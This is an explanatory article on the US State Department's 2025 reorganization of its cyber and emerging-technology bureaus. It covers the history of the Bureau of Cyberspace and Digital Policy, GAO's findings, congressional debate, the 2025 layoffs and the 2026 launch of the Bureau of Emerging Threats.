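# The 2025 reorganization of the State Department's technology and cyber bureaus

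## How the department handled cyber and technology diplomacy before 2025

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganization of the US Department of State that included its technology offices. He moved the bureau that deals with other governments on cyberattacks, telecommunications and internet rules to a lower place in the department, dropped a small office that coordinated diplomacy on artificial intelligence (AI), and created a Bureau of Emerging Threats to address hostile uses of AI, cyber tools and space. Layoffs followed in July 2025. The Bureau of Emerging Threats opened in March 2026, and in August 2026 the Senate confirmed an ambassador to lead the cyber bureau.

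The two existing units were the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP), created in April 2022, and the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (S/TECH), created in January 2023. They resulted from a long debate over whether one bureau should handle the security, economics and freedom of the internet.

### The chain of command

*Title 22* of the U.S. Code, which contains the federal statutes on foreign relations, sets the department's top ranks. The secretary of state runs the department with two deputy secretaries, one of them for management and resources. Below them, the law allows up to six under secretaries and 24 assistant secretaries. An under secretary supervises a group of bureaus, and an assistant secretary usually heads a single bureau. Each bureau covers either a region or a subject, such as arms control or refugees, and contains smaller offices.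 A few offices sit outside this hierarchy and are part of the secretary's own staff.

A bureau's place in the reporting chain determines who settles its disputes and whose priorities it serves. The Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security is responsible by law for security policy, arms control and nonproliferation, so a cyber bureau in that group reports to an official whose job is security. If that bureau disagreed with the economic bureau about limits on sending data across borders, the dispute would have to pass through two under secretaries to reach the deputy secretary, their lowest common superior. Disputes involving a bureau that reports directly to the deputy secretary go through fewer steps, and no single under secretary's portfolio shapes that bureau's work.

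### The plan for a security bureau, 2019–2021

The department created a separate office for cyber diplomacy in 2011. The Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues was part of the secretary's office, led the department's work with other countries on cyber issues and worked with the other federal agencies in the field, according to *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee for the Government Accountability Office (GAO, Congress's auditor). Politico Pro's *The State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy* names Christopher Painter as coordinator from 2011 to 2017. His office handled only part of the department's cyber and technology diplomacy. A division of the economic bureau handled international telecommunications, as the organization chart in GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) shows, and the human rights bureau worked on internet freedom. The Hill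 reported that Rex Tillerson, President Trump's first secretary of state, later merged the coordinator's office with another part of the department.

House members proposed the Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2019, which would have set up one office for international cybersecurity, the digital economy and internet freedom. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2019, but the full House never took it up. In June the department notified Congress that it planned instead to create a Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies (CSET), which would handle only security and report to the arms control under secretary. Digital economy work would stay with the economic bureau.

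Bugos (2021) reports in *State Reviews Plans for New Tech Bureau* that the bureau would have a budget of $20.8 million and 80 full-time staff, drawn from the cyber coordinator's office and from an office for emerging security challenges in the arms control bureau. It would be led by an ambassador-at-large, who is responsible for a subject rather than a country. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary, argued in October 2020 that the department needed full-time specialists for the security problems of fast-moving technologies, among which he included AI and machine learning, quantum science, hypersonic weapons and outer space. The idea that the department's security side should handle AI therefore predates the 2025 plan.

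Eliot Engel, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put a hold on the notification because he objected to the bureau's narrow scope. Congress and outside experts had repeatedly warned that economic interests and internet freedom had to be elevated along with security. Secretary Mike Pompeo approved the bureau anyway on January 7, 2021, two weeks before the administration left office. The State Department's press note, *Secretary Pompeo Approves New Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies Bureau* (2021), cited the growing challenge from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the reason for the decision. It gave the bureau the tasks of securing critical technologies, making cyber conflict less likely and "prevailing in strategic cyber competition."

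GAO reviewed the plan twice and objected both times. For its September 2020 report, *Cyber Diplomacy*, GAO interviewed officials at the six departments that work with State on cyber matters (Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury). All six said State had not told them about the plan or involved them in it. GAO saw a risk of fragmented and duplicated work, and recommended that State consult the other agencies. State refused, replying that they had no stake in an internal reform and that it knew of none that had consulted State before reorganizing their own cyber offices. That complaint may have been fair, but it did not reduce the risk of duplication.

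The second review, GAO's January 2021 report *Cyber Diplomacy*, examined the plan's design. When GAO asked for the evidence behind the plan, State provided briefing slides and a memo to the secretary. In the memo, State did not explain how it would coordinate on issues involving both cybersecurity and the digital economy, or how two separate bureaus would agree on one U.S. position. The slides and memo also did not support the proposed budget and staffing. State replied that it had no trouble coordinating cybersecurity policy while the plan was under discussion.

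GAO did not accept State's reply as proof, though the reply had more merit than GAO allowed. The economic bureau already handled telecommunications and digital economy work, so CSET would have kept an existing division rather than created one. It would, however, have moved the coordinator's staff from an office with a general cyber remit to a bureau with a security remit under an arms control official. GAO found that State had not shown its reasons, but it never found that a security bureau was the wrong design.

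### The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy

Pompeo's bureau never opened. Antony Blinken, President Biden's secretary of state, put the plan under review. In May and June 2021 the department consulted Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security, the National Security Council and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which it had earlier refused to do. It also assessed its gaps in staff and skills. After the review, Blinken announced a single bureau for security, digital policy and digital freedom on October 27, 2021, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The new bureau was close to the one proposed in the House bill.

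CDP opened in April 2022. The Record's *State Department launched new cyber bureau* described it as a merger of three existing teams, and GAO's chart shows every position in the coordinator's office and in the economic bureau's telecommunications division moving into it. Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat, ran the bureau until its first ambassador-at-large, Nathaniel Fick, arrived. Fick, a former Marine who had led the security software company Endgame, was sworn in on September 21, 2022, according to the biography in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nathaniel C. Fick* (2024). He reported to the deputy secretary.

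The bureau had three policy units and a fourth for planning and administration. The staff numbers are those in GAO's 2024 report.

| Unit | Work | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| International Cyberspace Security | Talks on the stability and security of cyberspace, at the UN, in regional bodies and with single countries | 37 |
| International Information and Communications Policy | Secure and competitive networks, including 5G; licensing, sanctions enforcement and supply chains in telecommunications | 37 |
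| Digital Freedom | Privacy, human rights, civic engagement and government interference online | 6 |
| Strategic Planning and Communications | Planning, press, relations with Congress, management of foreign aid programs | Not given |

Digital freedom had equal billing in the name of the reform, but with six people it was a small partner.

For fiscal 2022 the department gave CDP $18 million and 92 positions. GAO's figures for the next year differ. The 2024 report gives $21 million, while Love-Grayer gave about $24 million for both 2023 and 2024, with 108 positions. By either figure, the bureau's budget was close to the one planned for CSET, but its responsibilities were broader. In addition to its own budget, CDP could draw on a fund for aid to other countries that Congress created in the CHIPS Act of 2022, the law on semiconductor manufacturing. The fund provided the department with $100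 million a year over five years for secure telecommunications and chip supply chains.

Costa Rica illustrates why the merger's supporters wanted the subjects together. After a year of ransomware attacks that disrupted health care, tax collection and customs there, the department announced $25 million in March 2023 for a national center to detect and respond to such attacks. It was also advising Costa Rica on building a 5G network with suppliers the US government trusted. Under the older structure, the first task would have belonged to the cyber coordinator and the second to the economic bureau.

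### What the law requires

Congress wrote CDP into law on December 23, 2022, eight months after the bureau opened, in the State Department authorization that was part of the fiscal 2023 defense act. The bureau's head must have the rank of ambassador and needs Senate confirmation. The law lists twenty duties for the head, who is the department's principal official on cyberspace and the secretary's adviser on it. Some duties concern security, such as coordinating with allies after a serious cyberattack. Others are commercial, such as defending the free flow of data across borders and opposing unreasonable foreign demands on American companies. The head must also promote human rights on the internet, including freedom of speech and religion. The list does not mention AI, although the last item lets the secretary assign other matters.

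The law says that the bureau's head "shall report to the Deputy Secretary of State" unless the secretary follows a set procedure for changing this. Although the heading calls this arrangement the "initial placement," the law sets no end date for it. When Blinken announced the bureau, he had promised only that its head would report to Deputy Secretary Wendy Sherman for at least the first year, according to Bloomberg Law's *State's Cyber Diplomacy Bureau Props Up Anti-Hacking Alliances*.

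To move the bureau, the secretary must act at least 15 days before the change. The first step is to consult the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The secretary must also send both committees a report, which has to

- confirm that the secretary has sought the views of other federal bodies with a role in international cyber policy, and of the parts of the department that deal with it, including those under each of six named under secretaries;
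- describe the new reporting line and justify it;
- include a plan for how the new line will *better* enable the head to carry out the statutory duties, including their security, economic and human rights aspects.

The new superior must be an under secretary or someone higher. A secretary who consults the committees, files the report and waits 15 days may move CDP even if both committees object. Counsel Stack's *Organization of Department of State*, an annotated copy of the section current through Public Law 119-73, lists no amendment to these provisions since 2022.

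The same act required an international cyberspace strategy within a year, with a review of whether the department "is properly organized" to carry it out. The department published the strategy in May 2024, about five months late. Each new president must update the strategy within a year of inauguration.

### The special envoy's office and AI

A different unit, S/TECH, handled AI. It began work on January 3, 2023, and the State Department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) gave it the task of developing and coordinating foreign policy on biotechnology, advanced computing, AI and quantum technology. The office's web page, *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology*, called it the department's focal point for both competition and cooperation with allies in these fields. The special envoy post was vacant when the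 office opened, and Seth Center, a civil servant who had worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, built up the office as deputy envoy.

The department created S/TECH less than a year after merging its cyber teams. Center told Federal News Network that cyber and digital diplomacy was a relatively mature field, while emerging technology was a newer one. Officials across the department already dealt with AI or biotechnology in terms of security, economics or social effects. S/TECH, a small office close to the leadership, was meant to connect their work, so it coordinated other officials' AI diplomacy as much as it conducted its own.

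The division of responsibilities was unclear from the start. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, noted that the department had not defined how the new office related to its existing science and technology adviser. CDP officials told GAO that their work overlapped with S/TECH's, for instance where AI policy involves internet governance. They said CDP covered broad cyber and digital questions while S/TECH built partnerships on emerging technology, but that division still left a good deal of AI work to both offices.

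Accounts conflict on whom S/TECH reported to. FedScoop's *State Department launches special envoy focused on diplomacy and emerging tech*, written in the week of the launch, described Center as reporting to the deputy secretary through Fick, and GAO described the same arrangement in January 2024. But Love-Grayer told Congress in April 2025 that S/TECH reported directly to the secretary. One source of the confusion may be that job notices on USAJOBS placed S/TECH "within the Office of the Secretary," which described its position on the organization chart but not necessarily its reporting line. The two earlier accounts are specific and agree, so S/TECH more likely reported through Fick in 2023 and early 2024. The department may have changed the arrangement later, though Love-Grayer's testimony mentions no change. If S/TECH did report through Fick, one ambassador supervised both cyber diplomacy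 and the coordination of AI diplomacy.

### GAO's findings in 2024

GAO judged that creating CDP had helped the department's cyber diplomacy. An ambassador could meet higher-ranking foreign officials than a coordinator could, and Fick led the American delegation to a G20 ministerial meeting on the digital economy in Bengaluru in August 2023. Officials said that the merger had reduced bureaucracy and given cyber issues more weight inside the department. A session on cyber issues at the 2023 conference of American ambassadors filled up. GAO also checked the reform against eight practices of good reorganization, including clear leadership, a plan with milestones and attention to recruitment, and found that State had addressed them all.

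The GAO report is favorable, but most of its evidence for the benefits came from the department's own officials, and the eight practices measure how well an agency manages a reform, not what the reform achieves abroad. The gains officials described came from the ambassador's rank, bureau status and the merger of teams. GAO did not separately examine the effect of reporting to the deputy secretary, so its report cannot be used to estimate how much CDP would lose by moving under an under secretary.

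The department still had problems with overlapping responsibilities and staffing. It had deliberately left responsibility for cyber issues shared among bureaus, and officials sorted out who did what case by case. For example, CDP's six-person freedom unit and the human rights bureau both dealt with free speech online. CDP supplied technical expertise, while the human rights bureau ran the diplomacy and paid for civil society projects. CDP also needed more and better-trained staff. Fick wanted a trained cyber and digital officer in every embassy by the end of 2024, and by March 2025 the bureau had trained more than 250 officers. But Fick recognized that competing with private companies for specialists would be hard. On April 29, 2025, the same month as Rubio's announcement, Love-Grayer told the House subcommittee that keeping enough expert staff was still a challenge, "particularly in light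 of efforts to consolidate State's functions."

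## The April 2025 plan and the arguments over it

On April 22, 2025, Rubio announced the reorganization to his staff and published a new organization chart. In an essay on the department's Substack page, he blamed the department's failures on its procedures more than on a lack of money or talent. Bureaus fought for a place in the approval chain for even routine memos, he wrote, and then agreed on long drafts "stripped of all meaning." He said employees with good ideas saw turf battles weaken those ideas until the employees gave up. He also accused some offices of working against the president's policies. His examples were the bureaus for human rights and refugees, and an office for countering foreign disinformation that he had closed the week before. The essay does not mention CDP, S/TECH or AI.

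The plan would cut the number of bureaus and offices from 734 to 602 and move another 137 within the department, according to Government Executive's *State to slash 15% of domestic staff, eliminate 132 offices* (2025). It would also cut domestic staff by 15 percent, or more than 2,000 people, with layoff notices due by July 1. The Washington Examiner's *State Department announces ‘comprehensive’ internal reorganization* (2025) gave a much lower figure of 700 positions, taken from the Free Press, a news site. By late May, the department expected up to 3,448 departures, nearly half of them voluntary, which was closer to the higher figure.

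### The technology offices on the chart

Rubio moved CDP from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for economic growth, energy and the environment. He also proposed a Bureau of Emerging Threats in the arms control under secretary's group. The State Department's *Proposed New Org Chart* (2025) showed the new bureau's name and an assistant secretary, but did not describe its work or staff. Cybersecurity Dive, citing The Washington Post, reported that the bureau would focus on cybersecurity and the spread of AI, among other areas. The chart did not show whether CDP would keep its own security staff.

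Adam Segal, who directs the digital and cyberspace policy program at the Council on Foreign Relations, noticed that S/TECH was missing from the plan. Its absence was weaker evidence of a change than it looked, because the chart of the existing structure had no separate box for S/TECH either. Both charts had one general box for special envoys and representatives. The Office of the Science and Technology Adviser, however, had its own box under the economic under secretary on the old chart and none on the new one.

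The department settled the question on May 29, when it sent Congress a revised and much longer version of the plan. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) said that the department would abolish both offices and transfer their functions to CDP, under a new deputy assistant secretary for critical and emerging technologies. The special envoy's assignments would therefore continue under a lower-ranking official.

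An early Nextgov/FCW article about the chart, *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg*, wrongly reported that the Bureau of Intelligence and Research, the department's own intelligence agency, would move into Emerging Threats. The chart shows two separate bureaus, each with its own assistant secretary. In the May notification, the department kept the intelligence bureau in the secretary's group and formed Emerging Threats from cyber and arms control offices.

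### The case for the plan

Rubio's complaint about duplication applied to the department's work on technology. CDP, S/TECH, the science adviser and a science cooperation office in the environmental bureau all worked with other governments on technology. CDP officials had already told GAO that their work overlapped with S/TECH's. The plan would bring functions of all four into one bureau.

People outside his staff also supported his complaint about approvals. Tibor Nagy, a former assistant secretary for African affairs, wrote in The Hill's *Rubio’s State Department scale-down* that important policy papers were like a Christmas tree on which every single-issue bureau wanted to hang an ornament. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations described one- and two-page documents that needed an astonishing number of internal clearances. Its author also argued that nobody had seriously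 reorganized the department to deal with China.

The Republican chairmen of both foreign policy committees backed Rubio. The Fiscal Times' *Rubio Unveils Plan to Overhaul the State Department* (2025) reported that Senator Jim Risch praised a plan to remake the department for this century. Representative Brian Mast argued in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds State Department Reforms* (2025) that bureaucracy kept the department from responding to changes in warfare and diplomacy, and that the plan would make the department "leaner and meaner." He gave no reason specific to cyber or technology policy.

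The department gave its reasons for moving CDP in a two-page report attached to the May notification. The bureaus under the economic under secretary promote American trade and business abroad, and CDP promotes the American technology industry and its standards. The department argued that putting them under one official would make CDP's work part of trade and commercial diplomacy. This reasoning is sensible for much of what CDP does. Persuading a government to buy network equipment from a trusted supplier is partly a commercial negotiation, and the economic bureaus have the contacts for it. The department's claim that the move would "elevate" CDP's central functions is harder to accept, since the bureau's head would lose direct access to the deputy secretary.

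The best argument for the security half of the plan came from two former deputy assistant secretaries who disliked much of the rest. In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Schwartz and Wier (2025) called the proposed staff cuts worrying but welcomed a stronger under secretary for arms control. That office dates from 1999, when the department absorbed an independent arms control agency. Since then, they argued, officials responsible for regions and countries had sidelined it, and presidents of both parties had given important negotiations to special envoys outside it. Rubio would add the counterterrorism and law enforcement bureaus to those under the under secretary, doubling the group's staff based on 2024 numbers. The under secretary could then offer a country military training, police aid and counterterrorism help as one package, and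 make it conditional on cooperation over nuclear proliferation.

Schwartz and Wier found the role of Emerging Threats unclear. They still expected it to make the department more effective, because the security problems of AI, quantum technology and biotechnology necessarily involve the under secretary's other bureaus. An office negotiating over AI in weapons, for example, needs colleagues who know arms control. They also described the new bureau as building on the position of Biden's special envoy for emerging technology, but the department had assigned that envoy's functions to CDP three weeks earlier. Under the plan, the arms control group would handle security threats from AI, while the economic group would inherit the office created to coordinate all AI diplomacy.

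Their argument also depended on resources. In fiscal 2024 the arms control under secretary had the smallest personal staff of any policy under secretary, and the next smallest was almost 50 percent larger. If the office stayed that small, CDP's security staff would move from a bureau under the deputy secretary to a group with a long record of being overruled or ignored.

### The case against

Christopher Painter, the former cyber coordinator, told Cybersecurity Dive that cybersecurity would probably get less attention if it stayed with CDP under the economic under secretary, because that was "not a place for hard security issues." If the department instead divided the work between two bureaus with different superiors, he said, the likely result was conflicting policies and turf battles. The April chart did not show which arrangement Rubio intended, but the May notification confirmed that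 the work would be divided.

Segal also objected to the division, arguing that protecting networks and building them abroad support each other, so separating the two "does not make sense." He predicted that technology policy would fragment and that offices would compete over it. CDP was partly meant to solve those problems, and Rubio had promised to end turf battles.

Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent, made a similar point but emphasized the law more. King had co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which first recommended creating CDP. He told Nextgov/FCW that splitting up the bureau's work to concentrate on economics would reduce its authority on national security and contradict the statute.

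### The House hearing of April 29

A week after the announcement, the House subcommittee on Europe held a hearing on CDP to prepare a new State Department authorization bill. No one from the administration testified. The chairman, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, said few administration officials had yet been confirmed. CyberScoop reported that Democrats attacked the planned split and that the expert witnesses warned against changing what already worked. The full transcript, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Shaping the Future of Cyber Diplomacy* (2025), records more flexible views, especially near the end.

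William Keating of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat, said Rubio had presented the plan without meaningful consultation with Congress. He objected that it would split cyber policy in half and create the duplication it was supposed to remove. Self did not defend either the plan or the existing structure at length. He credited CDP with helping Costa Rica after its ransomware attacks and with steering undersea cable projects in the Pacific toward trusted, mostly American companies. He also questioned how much authority the bureau had, and later told the witnesses that it was "probably not going to stay under the deputy secretary."

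Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on China, testified that the plan appeared to put cybersecurity work at risk and to contradict Congress's guidance. Her main example of why the subjects should stay together was undersea cables. Companies lay cables where they expect customers, she said, but CDP could add a little foreign aid, bring in allied governments and combine both with private investment so that cables also reached places that matter to the US military. But when Self asked about the bureau's position, Fixler said that its exact place might matter less than keeping its capabilities together.

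Latesha Love-Grayer of GAO agreed about integration but gave more weight to rank. GAO had found that reporting to the deputy secretary helped CDP's ambassador win support for major decisions and obtain resources. Under an under secretary, she said, the bureau might have to compete for resources, and placing it in either the economic or the arms control group would signal which part of its work came first. Her remarks go further than GAO's 2024 report, which did not examine the reporting line separately. When Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, asked how the administration's foreign aid cuts would affect CDP, Love-Grayer said GAO had not yet assessed this.

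Theodore Nemeroff, a former National Security Council official who had co-founded the company Verific AI, wanted CDP to treat all the layers of digital technology as one problem. He argued that an adversary can get into a country's systems by hacking them or by selling it untrusted cables, data centers or 5G equipment, and that the damage to American security is similar. He extended the argument to AI, saying that the networks and data centers a country buys now will shape which AI systems it uses later, and that American companies face cheap, openly available competitors such as the Chinese model DeepSeek. Asked about the organization chart, he said there was no perfect answer. If CDP reported to either under secretary, he said, that official would have to care about its whole mission, and the deputy secretary would have to keep representing all of it in meetings with other agencies.

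The witnesses could accept a different superior for CDP, with varying reluctance, but they were much firmer about keeping the bureau in one piece. Although the demotion attracted attention because it was visible on the chart, the witnesses worried more about splitting the bureau, which the chart did not show.

### Whether one bureau had prevented conflict

Self's opening statement contained the strongest evidence that the 2022 merger had not ended turf battles. He said the department had agreed to a UN cybercrime treaty against CDP's recommendations, even though CDP led on the policy. He gave no details, and none of the witnesses answered him. Love-Grayer had listed CDP's support for the treaty negotiations among its diplomatic work. Both statements can be true, since CDP could have taken part in the talks and lost the argument over the result.

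Love-Grayer's later answer to Young Kim, a California Republican, suggests where such conflicts came from, though she did not connect it to the treaty. The bureau for international narcotics and law enforcement also works on cybercrime, leading much of the related foreign aid and taking part in multilateral diplomacy. GAO found that this bureau and the human rights bureau met regularly with CDP, but the three still had trouble deciding who should lead.

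The treaty example therefore counts against any claim that CDP had brought cyber diplomacy under one authority. It gives less support to Rubio's plan, because the disputes GAO described were between CDP and other bureaus. The plan split CDP itself, whose security and telecommunications staff had answered to one ambassador. A disagreement between them about a Chinese-built cable would now have to go through two under secretaries. GAO had found in 2021 that the department could not explain how it would coordinate across the same divide in the bureau Pompeo planned. And if CDP had lost a dispute while its head reported to the deputy secretary, moving it lower in the department was unlikely to help it win later ones.

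On cybercrime, though, the plan moved the law enforcement bureau into the same group as CDP's former security offices, so a single under secretary could settle disputes between them. None of the plan's supporters raised this advantage at the hearing.

Costa Rica is the best evidence for what the old arrangement achieved. Nemeroff said that help after the 2022 attacks had made closer cooperation on telecommunications possible. Love-Grayer told the subcommittee that Costa Rica's reforms, made with CDP's help, had given Intel the confidence to invest $1.2 billion there, which she thought it probably would not have done otherwise. Intel's decision had many causes, so this is a judgment, but the case illustrates the link between security aid and American business that both sides said they wanted. Two separate bureaus could have produced the same result only by coordinating closely.

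### Whether the plan complied with the law

To change CDP's reporting line, the secretary must consult two committees, report to them and wait 15 days. The law does not require Congress to approve that change, although Cybersecurity Dive wrote that Congress must approve any restructuring. The April announcement did not breach the rule, because Rubio said in a press statement quoted by NAFSA, an association of international educators, that the department would make the changes over several months. The department sent its report to Congress on May 29 and aimed to finish the reorganization by July 1. Whatever Keating thought of the weeks before the announcement, briefings for Congress between the announcement and the changes could also count as consultation.

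The report's content is more doubtful. By law, it had to confirm that Rubio had sought the views of other federal agencies involved in international cyber policy. The State Department wrote that it had consulted people inside and outside the department, and described briefings for Congress and talks with its own bureaus. About other agencies, it said only that Rubio, who was also serving as national security adviser, had "considered interagency equities" and found the moves to be in the government's interest. It named no agency that had given an opinion. Rubio may have known the agencies' positions from coordinating them as national security adviser, but the law still required him to ask them. GAO had criticized the department for the same omission in 2020.

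The report also had to include a plan for how the new reporting line would help CDP's head better carry out the bureau's security, economic and human rights duties. The department discussed the economic duties and wrote that "certain functions" would move elsewhere. Under the main notification, three security offices would go to Emerging Threats and the coordinator for digital freedom to the under secretary for public diplomacy. By GAO's 2024 count, those units had 43 of the 80 people in CDP's three policy units, so Keating's estimate of "half" was about right. The department never explained how losing the security and digital freedom staff would improve CDP's work in those fields.

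Under the U.S. Code, CDP's head would still have to lead the department's cybersecurity diplomacy and advise the secretary on serious cyber incidents, although most of the people doing that work would report to someone else. The transfer is not clearly illegal, because the law does not list the offices CDP must contain and provides for the bureau's head to work with other bureaus. The law also lets the secretary exercise powers that Congress gave to other department officials, but with exceptions for what the same section provides, and CDP's duties are in that section. Recruitment is a smaller practical problem. Congress allowed the secretary to hire up to 25 people for cyber positions outside the usual hiring and pay rules, but only in CDP, so the permission would not automatically extend to the security offices in their new bureau.

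King and Painter thus had a stronger case about what Congress intended than about what it prohibited. Rubio could change CDP's superior by following the procedure, even if his report was thin. Dividing the bureau was harder to reconcile with the duties in the law, yet the department told Congress that it did not currently plan to propose legislative changes. The statute sets no penalty for an inadequate report, which left any challenge largely to committees whose chairmen supported the plan. Roll Call's *Rubio revises State Department overhaul plan amid Democratic blowback* (2025) reported that Mast's committee hoped to produce an authorization bill later that year, which could write much of Rubio's proposal into law.

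## How the plan was carried out, July 2025 to late 2026

A court order kept the department from laying anyone off by July 1, its target date for completing the reorganization. Labor unions, nonprofit organizations and local governments had sued over President Trump's plans for layoffs across the federal government, and on May 22, 2025, a federal district court in California issued an injunction blocking the plans. The U.S. Supreme Court suspended the injunction on July 8, in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, while the appeal continued. This allowed the State Department to go ahead. The justices thought the government would probably succeed in showing that Trump's executive order on the layoffs was lawful, but they expressed "no view on the legality" of any single agency's plan, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

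Three days later, on July 11, the department began a reduction in force, the formal procedure for laying off staff when an agency abolishes their positions. Bloomberg News' *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025) reported that the layoffs covered 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers with domestic assignments. Nearly 3,000 people would leave in total, including those departing voluntarily. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Foreign Service officers would lose their jobs after 120 days of paid or administrative leave and most civil servants after 60. On July 10, Rubio had defended the cuts, saying that the positions in a closed bureau are no longer needed and that some cuts would eliminate positions, "not people."

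### The cuts to the cyber bureau

The department laid off fewer people than the 1,873 maximum it had given Congress in May, but it cut the technology offices more deeply than their staff had expected. CDP lost between nine and eleven people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The bilateral and regional affairs team lost five of its eight people, including its director, and the strategy office lost two, including a deputy director. Liesyl Franz, the deputy assistant secretary who led the bureau's security division, also received a termination notice, though as a senior executive she could appeal.

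Those layoffs amounted to roughly a tenth of the 108 positions GAO had counted, but CDP's total staff losses were larger. Other employees had already accepted offers of deferred resignation or early retirement, according to the CyberScoop opinion article *By gutting its cyber staff, State Department ignores congressional directives*. The department also reassigned Jennifer Bachus, the experienced acting head who had led CDP since Fick left in January, while the ambassador post was still vacant.

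The cuts to the regional team are hard to reconcile with the department's reasons for moving CDP. The team, part of the International Information and Communications Policy division, worked with individual governments on the subjects the department wanted to connect to trade and commercial diplomacy. The department kept the division in CDP but removed more than half the people who managed the division's relations with particular countries.

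The transfers changed the bureau more than the layoffs did. Cybersecurity Dive's account of where each part went largely matches the plan the department sent Congress in May.

| Part of CDP | Destination |
|---|---|
| International Cyberspace Security | Bureau of Emerging Threats, under the arms control under secretary |
| International Information and Communications Policy | Stayed in CDP |
| Foreign aid programs team | Stayed in CDP |
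| Strategy and communications team | Personal staff of the economic under secretary |
| Digital Freedom | Effectively closed, with many of its staff moving to the under secretary for public diplomacy |

CDP was also joining a shrinking part of the department. In its May notice, the State Department planned for the economic under secretary's group to lose 297 of its 709 people (42%) through layoffs and voluntary departures. The arms control group, which would receive CDP's security staff, was to lose 245 of 1,099 (22%).

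### The science and technology offices

CDP was supposed to lose some staff but also absorb S/TECH and the science offices, becoming a larger bureau for technology and science. *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) cites a former official who said the July layoffs had undermined this plan. The department dismissed many of the people CDP had expected to absorb, including specialists in AI and quantum computing.

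S/TECH lost all five of its civil servants. Some Foreign Service officers remained, but people familiar with the cuts did not know what would happen to them. The department closed the science cooperation office, removing about 17 officials, Foreign Service officers and contractors, according to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. Some contractors stayed on temporarily.

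Unlike S/TECH, the cooperation office negotiated and oversaw thousands of agreements on scientific collaboration, including those that give American researchers access to the particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER (McKenzie 2025, *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office*). Federal agencies must consult the State Department before making international agreements, and this office reviewed nearly all the scientific ones. Some agreements renew automatically, but others, including those with China and the European Union, do not. An employee told McKenzie that even where renewal was automatic, the government would lose the chance to negotiate better terms on research security and access to data.

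The May notice gave contradictory instructions about who would take over the cooperation office's work. One passage assigned it to CDP, while another assigned it to other offices in the environmental bureau. Employees who expected to be laid off handed their responsibilities to colleagues in other units, then learned on July 11 that some of those colleagues were losing their jobs too.

### The department's defense and the reply

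A department spokesperson told FedScoop that the layoffs preserved "critical core functions" and that other parts of the department were taking on essential work and staff. The spokesperson said many of the offices had been created for circumstances that had since changed, had drifted from their purpose, or duplicated the work of others. Merry Walker, a Foreign Service officer who had worked at S/TECH, agreed that there was some duplication in science and technology and had seen the logic of reorganizing it, but the choice of offices and positions to cut surprised her.

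As her distinction shows, the department's defense that it was removing duplication does not explain why it would assign the four offices' functions to CDP and then dismiss most of the specialists who performed them. Duplication is a good reason to merge offices, and a merged office may need fewer people. But Cole Donovan, who had spent ten years at the cooperation office, told FedScoop that cuts on this scale made no sense if the department expected the same workload. A new administration could legitimately decide that some of the work was not worth doing, but the department told Congress that the functions would continue.

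Christopher Painter, the former cyber coordinator, again objected mainly to the division of CDP. He called it "a recipe for turf wars" and said foreign governments and companies had valued having a single point of contact. Other critics told Cybersecurity Dive that the changes would slow the US response to major hacks and weaken the US position in UN talks. Most of these criticisms were forecasts, and some came from anonymous sources. One said that work had "ground to a halt," but this described only the first days after the layoffs.

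Risch, a leading supporter of the reorganization, still had concerns about it, including the role of science, technology and cyber. In *Risch Opening Statement at State Department Reform Hearing*, he said these were "not focused properly" and needed to be reworked.

### An illustration: another attack on Costa Rica

The organization charts show which offices would share the task if ransomware disrupted Costa Rica's customs and tax systems again and its government asked for the same help it received after 2022.

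Before July 2025, nearly everyone needed worked in CDP, under one ambassador. Judging by their names and the division they belonged to, the Office of Threat Management and Operational Coordination would have organized the emergency response, and the Office of International Engagement and Capacity Building would have planned the training and the national response center. The programs team would have managed the aid money, and the telecommunications staff would have advised on 5G suppliers.

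After the split, the emergency response and training staff would report to the arms control under secretary, while the aid managers and 5G advisers would report to the economic under secretary. The plan also created an aid coordination office in the bureau for the Western Hemisphere. It placed security aid under the arms control under secretary and gave the regional bureaus control of policy for almost all other aid. A center that protects a country's tax and customs systems from hackers could count as either kind of aid, so a third under secretary, who supervises the regional bureaus, might also have a say in it.

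Speed matters most in the first days after an attack. CDP had set up a program to send experts to a partner country in as little as two days, according to CyberScoop's opinion article. A person familiar with the bureau told Cybersecurity Dive that it was unclear whether the program would still work well with its support staff divided. Agreeing in advance on who can release money and send people would solve much of that problem. Long projects such as the $25 million response center would be harder, because the offices would have to keep agreeing on priorities for years. Coordinating police work against the attackers could become easier, however, since the law enforcement bureau now shares an under secretary with the cyber security staff.

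### The Bureau of Emerging Threats opens

The department formally notified Congress of the Bureau of Emerging Threats on Friday, March 20, 2026, and announced it the following Monday. The launch came during the war with Iran, which had begun with U.S. and Israeli military action in late February. The security company CrowdStrike had seen more activity by pro-Iranian hackers since then. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* reported that the bureau would focus on Iran, China, Russia, North Korea and foreign terrorist organizations.

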